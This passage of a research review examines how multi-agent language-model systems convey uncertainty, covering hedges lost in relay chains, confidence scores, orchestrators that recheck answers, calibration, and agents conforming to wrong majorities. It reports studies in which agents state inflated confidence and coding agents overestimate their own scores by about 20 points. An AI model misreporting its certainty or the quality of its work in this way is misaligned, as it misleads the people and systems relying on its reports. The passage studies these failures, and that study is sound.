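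Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that tentative claims become firm as their hedges disappear, but in this experiment some hedged claims may have disappeared altogether. In the article, a councilman warns that the budget is likely to increase. An agent that drops "likely" presents his forecast as fact, while one that drops the whole warning leaves the reader uninformed but asserts nothing false. Claims and hedges had the same short half-life, so both kinds of loss probably occurred.

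In a more direct test of certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. The facts were the same in all ten, but the wording ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten were close to 4.4. The four most hedged versions gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points, and the five most assertive lost between 1.3 and 2.6.

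This result shows that certainty does not always rise when agents relay information. In Belem and colleagues' data, too, every model weakened some sentences, and Llama weakened more medical sentences than it strengthened. The two studies are easier to reconcile if models rewrite text towards their usual tone, so that a hedged finding tends to come out firmer and an overstated one may come out milder. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested also had a separate tendency to raise certainty.

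The narrowing of the range harms an orchestrator at least as much as the upward shift. It could correct for a uniform ten-point rise in confidence by subtracting ten points, but it can't tell sure reports from unsure ones once they have the same tone. The five versions that started out more assertive scored 3.06 points higher on average than the other five at the start of the chains, but only 0.25 points higher at the end. If the final scores were normally distributed, someone comparing one final text from each half could tell which had started out more assertive only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

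Both studies used instructions that gave the models little reason to attend to doubt, and few real systems pass a text through 100 agents. An orchestrator can specifically ask a worker how sure it is. Agents can also do better when they see more than the last message. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) built chains from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B in which every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three, a 0-to-1 score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed some true statements along with the unsupported ones.

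### What a report can carry

Besides its answer, a worker could send a confidence score, a written description of its doubts, or some of its internal states, which are the long lists of numbers a model computes before choosing each word.

A score is short and easy to compare with a threshold, but it can become separated from the claim it refers to. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes this as a risk when agents convert uncertainty into a new format. In the soundtrack example, a confidence of 60% could refer to who wrote the music or to where Zimmer was born, and the orchestrator could not determine which to check. With a written note that the film credits two composers, the orchestrator could determine that it should check who wrote the music. But a note takes up space, and the next agent may shorten it or make it sound more certain.

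Shi and colleagues argue that internal states can preserve uncertainty that the worker's written output leaves out. To test this, they used Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. For each question, the model wrote a search query, read the web search results and answered, and it repeated this process 20 times. The researchers grouped the 20 answers by meaning and labelled the question "uncertain" if the answers varied widely. They then tested whether a separate program could predict this label from what the model passed on.

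| What the receiving program got | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a confidence score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and internal states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The score added little to the answer alone, while the written description and the internal states added much more. The receiver could not have inferred the model's uncertainty from the question's difficulty, because the model was uncertain about equally often on questions labeled easy (78%) and hard (77%) in HotpotQA.

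This is still a narrow test, with one set of questions and one model, which Shi and colleagues chose partly because its uncertainty was easy to observe. On average, its 20 answers to a question had about eight different meanings. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. By one definition in the study, 79% of the questions were highly uncertain. If the labels in the table followed that definition, a program that called every question uncertain would have been about as accurate as the one that read the written descriptions. The AUROC figures don't have this problem.

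The labels also recorded whether the model's answers were unstable, not whether they were wrong. The experiment ended once the receiver had detected the doubt, so it doesn't show that an orchestrator would have made better decisions.

### Revising an inherited answer

The same group took that next step in November 2026. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, gave one agent some private evidence about a question and had it hand over its conclusions to a receiver, which then saw further evidence. The handoff listed the possible answers. Each came with a weight, like a probability, and with internal states that related to that particular answer. As new evidence arrived, a small trained network adjusted the weights. In simplified form,

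new weight of answer i ∝ old weight of answer i × e^(rᵢ),

where rᵢ is positive if the evidence favours answer i and negative if it counts against it. The program then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose new evidence doubles the weight of the second answer and leaves the others alone. Weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 become 0.27, 0.51 and 0.22, so the receiver changes its answer. Weights of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 become 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02, so it keeps the first answer. A receiver given only the first answer could not distinguish these cases. This calculation needs only the weights, as when equal partners exchange probabilities. The internal states are meant to help the network estimate how the new evidence bears on each answer.

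Shi and colleagues tested LProp with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on yes-or-no questions, maths questions and HotpotQA. It scored higher than four earlier methods in all eight combinations of model and test, but by widely varying margins. On HotpotQA with Mistral, LProp had an average F1 (word overlap with the reference answers) of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for the next-best method. On maths with Qwen, LProp scored 0.895 and the next-best method scored 0.892.

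LProp learned from labelled questions in each test, which could explain part of its lead. Comparing versions of the system that passed on different information is more informative. With Qwen3-8B, the full version corrected more wrong answers than versions that passed on only the weights or a text summary of up to 128 tokens. It also ended with the most correct answers on all four tests.

One rival method, from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), relies on words instead. The agent states its confidence and explains its concerns. If the confidence is below a cut-off, the program shows the agent its explanation and asks for a new response. On HotpotQA, this method came close to LProp with Qwen (0.51 against 0.53) but was far behind with Mistral (0.28 against 0.40). A weak model may be unable to describe its doubts or to resolve the ones it describes. LProp also used 61% fewer tokens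 on average because it didn't have to write out reflections.

### An orchestrator that accepts or rechecks

Information about a worker's uncertainty is useful only if the orchestrator acts on it. In *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026) built an orchestrator with an explicit rule for when to accept a worker's answer. The workers mostly ran on small versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.2, and the orchestrator on Gemini 2.0 Flash or 2.5 Flash.

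Whenever a worker answered, the system sampled four more answers from it and computed two measures. Semantic entropy sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all the answers agree, H is 0. Semantic density turns each answer into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and it is high when the points are tightly packed. Entropy is meant to catch answers that contradict each other, and density answers that are vague. The orchestrator accepted an answer if entropy was at most 1.1 and density at least 0.8. Otherwise it would usually ask again, try another worker or consult several workers at once.

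The entropy limit is quite permissive. If two of five answers are A, two are B and one is C, the entropy is 1.05, which is within the limit. Only a wider scatter, such as two answers of A and one each of B, C and D (1.33), exceeds it. The kind of near-tie that worries Shi and colleagues could therefore pass unless the density measure caught it.

The next table compares the percentage of correct answers with and without the rule. On JailbreakBench, an answer is correct if it safely handles a request for harmful content.

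| Test | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 25 | 61 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 19 | 41 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions needing several facts) | 70 | 78 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47 | 55 |
| MuSR (long deductions) | 73 | 74 |
| MMLU-Pro Law | 56 | 55 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96 | 93 |
| MuSiQue (combining facts from several sources) | 55 | 45 |
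| HotpotQA (combining facts from several sources) | 68 | 54 |

The rule helped most where workers tended to give vague or half-committed answers that a second attempt could improve. It hurt results on the two tests that require combining facts from several sources, where the extra rounds mostly repeated the same mistakes and turned many right answers into wrong ones. One of these tests, HotpotQA, is also the one on which Shi and colleagues recovered so much of a worker's doubt. An orchestrator that can detect doubt but not resolve it may be better off accepting the answer.

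A recheck can fail, as it did on Knowlton and colleagues' question about whether the founder of the University of Pittsburgh had much in common with the television judge Judith Sheindlin. In a run that used only density, the worker wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder. Its density was 0.65, so the orchestrator asked again. The worker kept its false assumption but expressed itself more uniformly, which raised the density to 0.803, and the orchestrator accepted the answer. In a run that used only entropy, the worker made the same mistake so consistently that the orchestrator never asked again. Using either measure alone gave worse results on StrategyQA than using no measure.

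This blind spot may matter more with better workers. When Knowlton and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the workers, the average entropy fell from 0.95 to 0.06, and in at least half of the cases all the samples had the same meaning. Such a model will often repeat its remaining mistakes across samples, and the rule accepts consistent answers. Overall accuracy was about the same as with the small workers, so the rule seems to have helped the small workers catch up.

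Knowlton and colleagues also ran most versions of the experiments only once, on up to 500 questions, which weakens the evidence. They did not include an orchestrator that rechecked the same number of answers at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing which answers to recheck.

### Reports with a place for what is missing

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the report itself. In this system, a planning agent divides a task into parts, and each part has its own orchestrator with a small team of researchers and verifiers. All the agents run on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

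A researcher has to fill in a form with what it investigated, what it found, and whether each condition in the question is supported, contradicted or unresolved. It also lists its sources, gives a confidence between 0 and 1 and describes any conflicts between the sources. In the soundtrack example, the form could mark Zimmer's birthplace as supported and the identity of "the composer" as unresolved, and name Howard under conflicts. The orchestrator would then know which point to settle, and could ask the user.

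The orchestrator combines these forms into a summary with references to the evidence, and marks its part of the task as resolved or unresolved. The label should depend on whether the evidence supports a complete answer, regardless of whether the workers have finished. If the part is unresolved, later parts still go ahead with whatever evidence there is, but the planner considers the label when deciding whether to draw up a new plan. Only claims with a word-for-word quotation and a source carry over to that plan. If time runs out, the final answer lists what remains unresolved so that the user knows about it.

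On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, the system answered 89.7% correctly. A simpler team of agents running on the same model got 87.3%, and a single agent got 73.9%. These figures do not show how much the form contributed. Deng and colleagues tested versions without new plans, without teams and without step-by-step planning, but they did not test one that removed only the labels. Even the effect of new plans is uncertain. On a sample of 200 questions, the full system got nine right that the version without new plans got wrong, and that version got four right that the full system got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

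The same sample gives some idea of how well the system detected its own difficulties. It drew up a new plan for 35 questions and answered 27 of them correctly (77%). It kept its first plan for the other 165 and answered 157 correctly (95%). Replanning was therefore a sign of difficulty, but eight of the 16 wrong answers came from runs in which the system kept its first plan.

### Rechecking, readability and mixed models

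Some developers may prefer to leave reports as they are and have the orchestrator check them. Shi and colleagues accept that checking is useful and often necessary, but point out that a check made after the handoff can't recover what the worker knew. That is true if the orchestrator only rereads the answer, but an orchestrator that repeats the search gets new evidence and might well find Howard's name itself. A fresh check can also expose an error that the worker never doubted and so could not have flagged.

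Checking a worker's answers takes resources and, as Knowlton and colleagues' results show, risks spoiling answers that were already right. A worker's doubts are most useful for deciding which answers to check when the orchestrator can't check them all. If checks are reliable and take few resources, the orchestrator can check everything and has less need to know how sure the worker was.

A different objection to internal states is that people can't read them. Someone investigating why a system gave bad medical advice can look up the sentence "the two studies disagree", but would learn nothing from a list of several thousand numbers. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend a readable summary alongside the internal states whenever people need to inspect the system. The final report to the user has to be in words anyway, so a system whose agents pass doubt to each other as numbers must eventually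 translate it, and may lose some of it then.

Internal states also work badly in systems that combine models from different makers. LProp's trained parts fit one model, and a developer who replaces that model may have to train them again. Outsiders can't read the internal states of a model they can use only through a company's interface. An orchestrator from one company with workers from another must therefore rely on text, scores and repeated sampling.

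A form like that of Deng and colleagues works with any model that can follow instructions, and a fixed field is harder to lose than a "may" in the middle of a sentence. But the form can't improve the worker's judgement, so a worker that misidentifies the founder of a university will still mark the claim as supported.

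## Whether stated confidence shows who is right

If agents often fail to notice their own mistakes, they state right and wrong answers with similar confidence, and there is much less reason to pass that confidence on. In that case, giving confident agents more weight in a debate or vote adds noise, while counting how many agents gave each answer loses nothing because it ignores confidence. Correcting the agents' probabilities using past outcomes only moves every report towards their average accuracy. An orchestrator that rechecks the least confident findings does little better than one that picks findings at random.

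### When 99% and 97% mean nearly the same

Two agents disagree on a yes-or-no question. One answers yes with 99% confidence, and the other answers no with 97% confidence. Taken at face value, the first report gives odds of 99 to 1 for yes, and the second gives odds of about 32 to 1 for no. Yes is then about three times as likely as no, which is a probability of 75%.

If these agents' answers are instead right 62% of the time when they state 99%, and 58% of the time when they state 97%, the odds of being right are 1.63 to 1 for the more confident agent and 1.38 to 1 for the other. The probability of yes then drops to 54%, so following the more confident agent is only slightly better than tossing a coin.

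A developer who knows this record can replace 99% with 62% and 97% with 58%. The table shows the effect if the agents state 99% and 97% equally often, and compares it with always stating their average accuracy of 60%.

| Score | As stated | Rescaled | Always 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.384 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Rescaling removes the calibration error, but the rescaled scores are hardly more useful than a constant 60%. Kumaran (2026) notes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that this kind of correction leaves the AUROC unchanged. RECONCILE's fixed scale would have given both answers the same weight, 0.8. Real scores can be this close. Hao and colleagues found that confidence averaged 99% for right answers and 97% for wrong ones.

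Even a good AUROC may not help settle a disagreement. Suppose an agent is right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, and states those figures as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions its AUROC is 0.77. But when two copies of this agent disagree on a hard question, both state 55%, so their confidence doesn't show which one is right.

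The same scores would work well for an orchestrator, which needs confidence to tell which findings, across many questions, should be checked. Debating agents need it to choose between two answers to the same question. Most measurements pool many questions, so they apply more directly to the orchestrator's problem. Lin and Hooi's count is an exception because it covers only cases where one agent was right and the other wrong.

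### Confidence that rises during a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested for overconfidence without an answer key by having agents hold debates that only one side could win. One agent argued for a policy and the other against it, on six motions adapted from a school debating championship. The study used ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's chat model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B.

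Each agent wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a rebuttal that had to quote the opponent's claims, and then a final speech. After each speech, each agent privately stated its own chance of winning from 0 to 100. Since exactly one side wins, the two numbers should add up to about 100.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four settings. The table shows average confidence (%) and the share of debates in which both sides finished above 75% confidence.

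| Setting | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7 |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0 |
| Two copies, with a prompt that gives the odds as 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0 |
| Two copies that see each other's confidence | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3 |

When different models debated, the two sides' final confidence scores added up to about 167 on average. When copies of one model debated each other, their confidence rose by 11 points, even though they had no reason to expect an advantage and their prompts described the opponent as equally capable. Their confidence still rose by seven points when the prompt gave the odds. Letting the agents see each other's confidence made almost no difference, which casts doubt on the idea that agents will correct their scores once those scores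 are visible.

Average confidence rose less, from 67% to 70%, when Prasad and Nguyen instead told agents to consider why the opponent could win. This prompt slowed the rise but did not remove the overconfidence agents started with.

These results show that the level of confidence was wrong, but not whether the more confident side argued better. Prasad and Nguyen tried to pick winners with AI judges, but the judges disagreed with each other and sometimes reversed their own verdicts. If both sides' confidence rises by ten points, the same side is still more confident, although there is less room at the top of the scale for differences between them. The agents also had to defend an assigned side rather than an answer they had worked out for themselves.

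In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) measured confidence on questions with known answers. Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 discussed 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model, chosen at random, answered first and stated its confidence. The other looked for flaws in the answer, and if they disagreed, each could reply once more.

Neither model stated a confidence below 60%, and both were generally as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. They were less confident on the harder types of question, so their confidence scores carried some information about difficulty. The prompt had encouraged the first speaker to be confident, because the models had expressed self-doubt at length in early trials. This probably raised the scores, but it doesn't obviously explain why they were as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

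Agents that defended their answers against criticism did not become less confident, and agents that gave in often became considerably more confident in their new answers than they had been in their old ones. Some increase is reasonable, since agreement is evidence that an answer is right. If two agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, the answers they agree on are right 94% of the time. But an agent that has just accepted the other's argument did not reach its answer independently, so its agreement justifies a smaller increase.

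The discussions still improved accuracy, from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek. In 577 cases, the first speaker was wrong with a confidence above 90%, and the agents' criticism exposed the mistake and led to a correction. A system that skipped the second agent whenever the first was that confident would have kept all 577 errors.

### What the scores track instead

Token probabilities might be a better guide than stated confidence, since the model doesn't write them as part of its message. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) examined them in debates between two GPT-4o-mini agents about how to grade essays. The "Constructor" argued for a range of grades, and the "Auditor" challenged its argument. A GPT-5-mini judge then rated how well each agent followed its instructions, justified its claims and used evidence from the essay. The judge also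 flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction.

Token probabilities identified the Constructor's critical failures with an AUROC of 0.804, but the Auditor's with only 0.634. On average, the probabilities also correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's ratings for the Constructor (0.34) as for the Auditor (0.18). These figures probably overstate how well the probabilities work, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising them and reported the strongest result for each set of essays.

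The figures also reflect whether another model considered the reasoning good or bad, not whether the answers were correct. Keramati and colleagues set out to compare token probabilities with correctness too, including on maths and factual questions, but their first results cover only judged quality in essay grading.

In the middle of a response, the Constructor's tokens had an average probability about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a supporting argument is more predictable than a critique. A system that trusted the agent with the higher token probabilities would therefore tend to favour the agent making a proposal over the one objecting to it, even when the objection was sound.

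Kumaran compared token probabilities and stated confidence with correctness. When Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. On one test, Gemma 4 gave its confidence as 100 more than 98% of the time. Stated confidence predicted correctness somewhat better in four reasoning models, with an AUROC of up to 0.77. Token probabilities had no clear advantage in these models, possibly because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole chain of thought rather than concentrated in the final answer.

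Kumaran then showed each model its answer again and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. This gap could arise if models withhold an answer when their estimate of its correctness falls below some threshold. To test this, Kumaran took the four models that answered without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether a model would give its answer (a median AUROC of 0.64 for confidence in words) but no longer predicted whether the answer was right (0.49).

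Stated confidence therefore seems to partly measure how committed a model is to its answer. Kumaran tested single models, not groups, but if the same holds in a debate, high stated confidence may identify the agent least willing to change its answer. Other agents would be wrong to treat that confidence as a sign of better evidence.

Models also state more confidence in answers presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested small and large versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They presented the same exam answer either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. On a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high",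 the difference was equivalent to 27 points.

This bias could help explain why both sides of a debate expect to win. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to show an agent its own answer as if someone else had written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this improved calibration. However, lowering all of an overconfident model's confidence scores would improve its calibration, even if the scores separated right from wrong answers no better than before.

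### How far newer models have improved

In early 2025, language models were highly overconfident on difficult questions. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, models that answered fewer than 10% correctly had calibration errors above 80 points. For newer models, a wiki article on the exam lists errors of 46 for Claude Opus 4.6, 49 for GPT-5 Pro and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

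Much of this improvement could come from higher accuracy rather than better self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 45.9% of the questions right, so a model with the same accuracy that gave 96% confidence for every answer would also have an error of 50. The test also exaggerates overconfidence because its makers kept only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used a more varied set of 200 multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation, and others asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores of the 15 models (0.103), about level with a person who had internet access (0.105). Claude was somewhat underconfident. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that an agent would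 get by guessing at random and stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and its confidence had almost no relation to its accuracy.

A model can score well on this test by distinguishing questions it can answer, like the maths one, from questions it can't, like the kiosk one. This is again a difference between questions, so a good score doesn't mean that confidence could settle a disagreement over a single question.

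In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Sánchez tested newer models as agents that searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. The table shows how two of the models did when the folder also contained many irrelevant documents.

| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: right |
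|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 6 | 17% | 0 | – |
| 60–79 | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| 80–89 | 26 | 65% | 3 | 33% |
| 90–100 | 81 | 89% | 118 | 81% |

GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, with an average stated confidence of 98%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Fable 5 used more of the scale. Treating all answers in a band as tied gives an AUROC of about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results may somewhat understate the models' performance, because the automatic grader rejected some right answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Across all six models in the test, 72% of answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but a provisional regrading reduced this share to about 50%.

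The same models looked much better calibrated when they judged whether portraits were real or AI-generated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, while Fable 5's was 5.7 points below its accuracy. Some models from a month earlier had been overconfident by up to 29 points. But GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was only 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and Fable 5's was 9.3 points higher.

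GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average for portraits, but for documents it was about 17 points too confident in its top confidence band, so a correction learned on one of these tasks would fail on the other.

Coding agents' confidence in their own work varies just as much from one model to the next. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 percentage points, and their estimates were largely unrelated to how well they had done on a given task. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by more than ten points. For example, it estimated 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. In a team that mixed these models, the less confident agent could easily have written the better program.

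Some results are more encouraging. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that when GPT-5.2 stated its highest level of confidence, that confidence was within one percentage point of its accuracy, although its overall calibration error was 0.12. On medical questions, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for GPT-5-nano. But GPT-5 got only about six of the 108 questions wrong, so its AUROC depends heavily on how confident it was in those few answers.

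Newer models are therefore less consistently overconfident than those of early 2025, and a few are underconfident. The evidence that they can rank their own answers by how likely they are to be correct is weaker and varies with the task. None of these tests measured how often the more confident of two disagreeing agents was right.

### Whether hedges do better than numbers

Agents often express doubt in words, and a listener could learn how much confidence another agent's words convey, even if that agent uses them unusually. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether such a mapping from words to confidence would work for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

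For each sentence in a model's answer, researchers sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They used this share as the model's underlying confidence and averaged it over all sentences with the same hedge. If, on average, nine in ten of the further answers were consistent with the sentences a model marked with "probably", then "probably" meant 90% for that model.

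These meanings were fairly accurate on new questions from the same set, with average errors of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On other sets, the errors grew to between 12 and 29 points, and GPT-5's rose from 11 to 26. Different hedges also tended to have similar meanings, so even an accurate dictionary would have listed few distinct meanings.

Most models kept their hedges in a similar order from one set to another, largely because "no hedge" counted as an entry. When Liu and Cohan left out "no hedge", the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the comparison.

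Liu and Cohan measured consistency, not correctness. Within that limit, the next agent can infer from a hedge that there is some doubt, but not reliably how much. An agent that paraphrases "possibly" as "probably" may therefore lose little information, while one that drops the hedge removes the distinction between hedged and unhedged claims, which carried over best from task to task.

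## How far agents follow a majority

An agent can have good reason to give up its own answer and match the others. If the others worked separately and are usually right, their agreement is good evidence, and an agent that ignored it would be wrong more often. But an agent that follows the others adds no evidence of its own, even though anyone counting answers will see one more vote.

### How sensible choices can mislead a group

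Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, showed how copying others can lead a whole group astray. In their theory, people choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the information behind them. An informational cascade starts when the next person does best to copy the earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests.

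Suppose agents choose in turn between A and B, which are equally likely to be right at the start. Each agent has a private signal, such as the result of its own search, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. If the earlier choices and an agent's own signal are equally strong evidence for opposite answers, the agent follows its signal.

The first agent chooses A, so its signal pointed to A. The second also chooses A, which it would do only if its signal pointed to A too. The third agent's signal points to B. Each signal favours the option it points to by odds of 7 to 3, so two signals for A and one for B give odds of 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3 in favour of A, a probability of 70%. The third agent therefore does best to choose A despite its own signal.

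It would also have chosen A if its signal had said A, so its choice tells the fourth agent nothing. The fourth agent is then in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. The hundredth agent sees 99 choices of A, but only two signals stand behind them. (If a tied agent tossed a coin instead, the second choice would be weaker evidence. The third agent would then have a 57% chance of being right with A and would still follow.)

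The first two signals are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again with the third agent. A long sequence therefore settles on the wrong answer in 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%, of cases, however many agents take part. It is about as accurate as a majority vote among five agents that answer separately (84%). A vote among 21 would be right 97% of the time.

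If the third agent stated well-calibrated confidence, the next agent could work out its signal, as in the exchanges of probabilities that Shi and colleagues studied. The third agent should be 70% sure of A if its signal is B, and 93% sure if its signal is A. If it stated 95% in both cases, the next agent couldn't tell which signal it had received.

A cascade is also fragile because little evidence supports it. The two signals give odds of about 5.4 to 1 for A. One new signal that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 for B, which is enough to reverse the choice.

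The theory assumes that agents know how reliable the others are and how they reached their choices, but a language model usually has neither piece of information. It may follow the majority too readily, for example by treating several copies of one model as independent sources, or it may keep an answer that the evidence no longer supports.

### Unanimous peers who are wrong

Most experiments on conformity use scripted peers so that researchers can control what the majority says. Soffer and colleagues ran a version of Asch's experiment on instruction-trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly by itself, and counted a response as conformity only if the model switched to the wrong answer that all seven peers had given.

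The conformity rate was 13.3% across all 12 models and 10.4% among the six that could solve at least 70% of the questions by themselves. People in Asch's 1951 experiment conformed about 32% of the time, slightly less than the rate he reported in his 1955 article. But on the line task alone, five of the 12 models conformed more often than Asch's subjects. All five had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and small models often did poorly on this task even without peers.

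Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. This fits informational influence, since an agent that is unsure of its own answer has more reason to rely on others. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the average conformity rate, to 6.7%.

Asch's subjects conformed far less when one companion told the truth, but the models did not. With one correct peer among the seven, their average conformity rate was 14.1%, about the same as with no correct peers. The table shows the percentage of the time that models of different sizes adopted the wrong answer as more of the seven peers gave the right one.

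| Models | No correct peers | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 27.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 3.5 |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 27 billion or more | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The smaller models kept following the wrong answer until it was close to losing its majority. This is roughly how agents would behave if they followed the vote count. If they were only avoiding being the sole dissenter, their behavior should have changed much more when the first correct peer appeared.

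Agents may also judge their peers by what those peers said earlier. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) measures this with BenchForm, a test of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions in which the tested model answers after six scripted peers. Weng and colleagues ran it on 11 models that are now old, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

Each model first answered alone. In the "Wrong Guidance" condition, the six peers then gave the same wrong answer. In "Trust", the peers gave right answers in several earlier rounds and a wrong one in the last. In "Doubt", they gave wrong answers in the earlier rounds and the right one in the last. Nobody told the model which answers had been right. The table shows the percentage of questions that a model got right alone but wrong in each condition.

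| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Average | 23.5 | 31.3 | 47.2 |

Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but the name doesn't suit the Doubt condition, where the peers were right in the last round and a model that got the question wrong had moved away from the majority. The high figures there show that a model can distrust its peers enough to abandon an answer it shares with them. In the other two conditions, peers generally had more influence after a run of right answers, although Gemma 2 was an exception.

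These rates also include every wrong answer, not just the one the peers gave. Some models might have changed their answers if they had simply received the question again.

### Flips that happen without any peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often that happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of these questions, each copy answered again in three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time:

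- It reconsidered its answer without learning anything about the other copies.
- It saw the other copies' answers, but not their reasons.
- It saw both the answers and the reasons.

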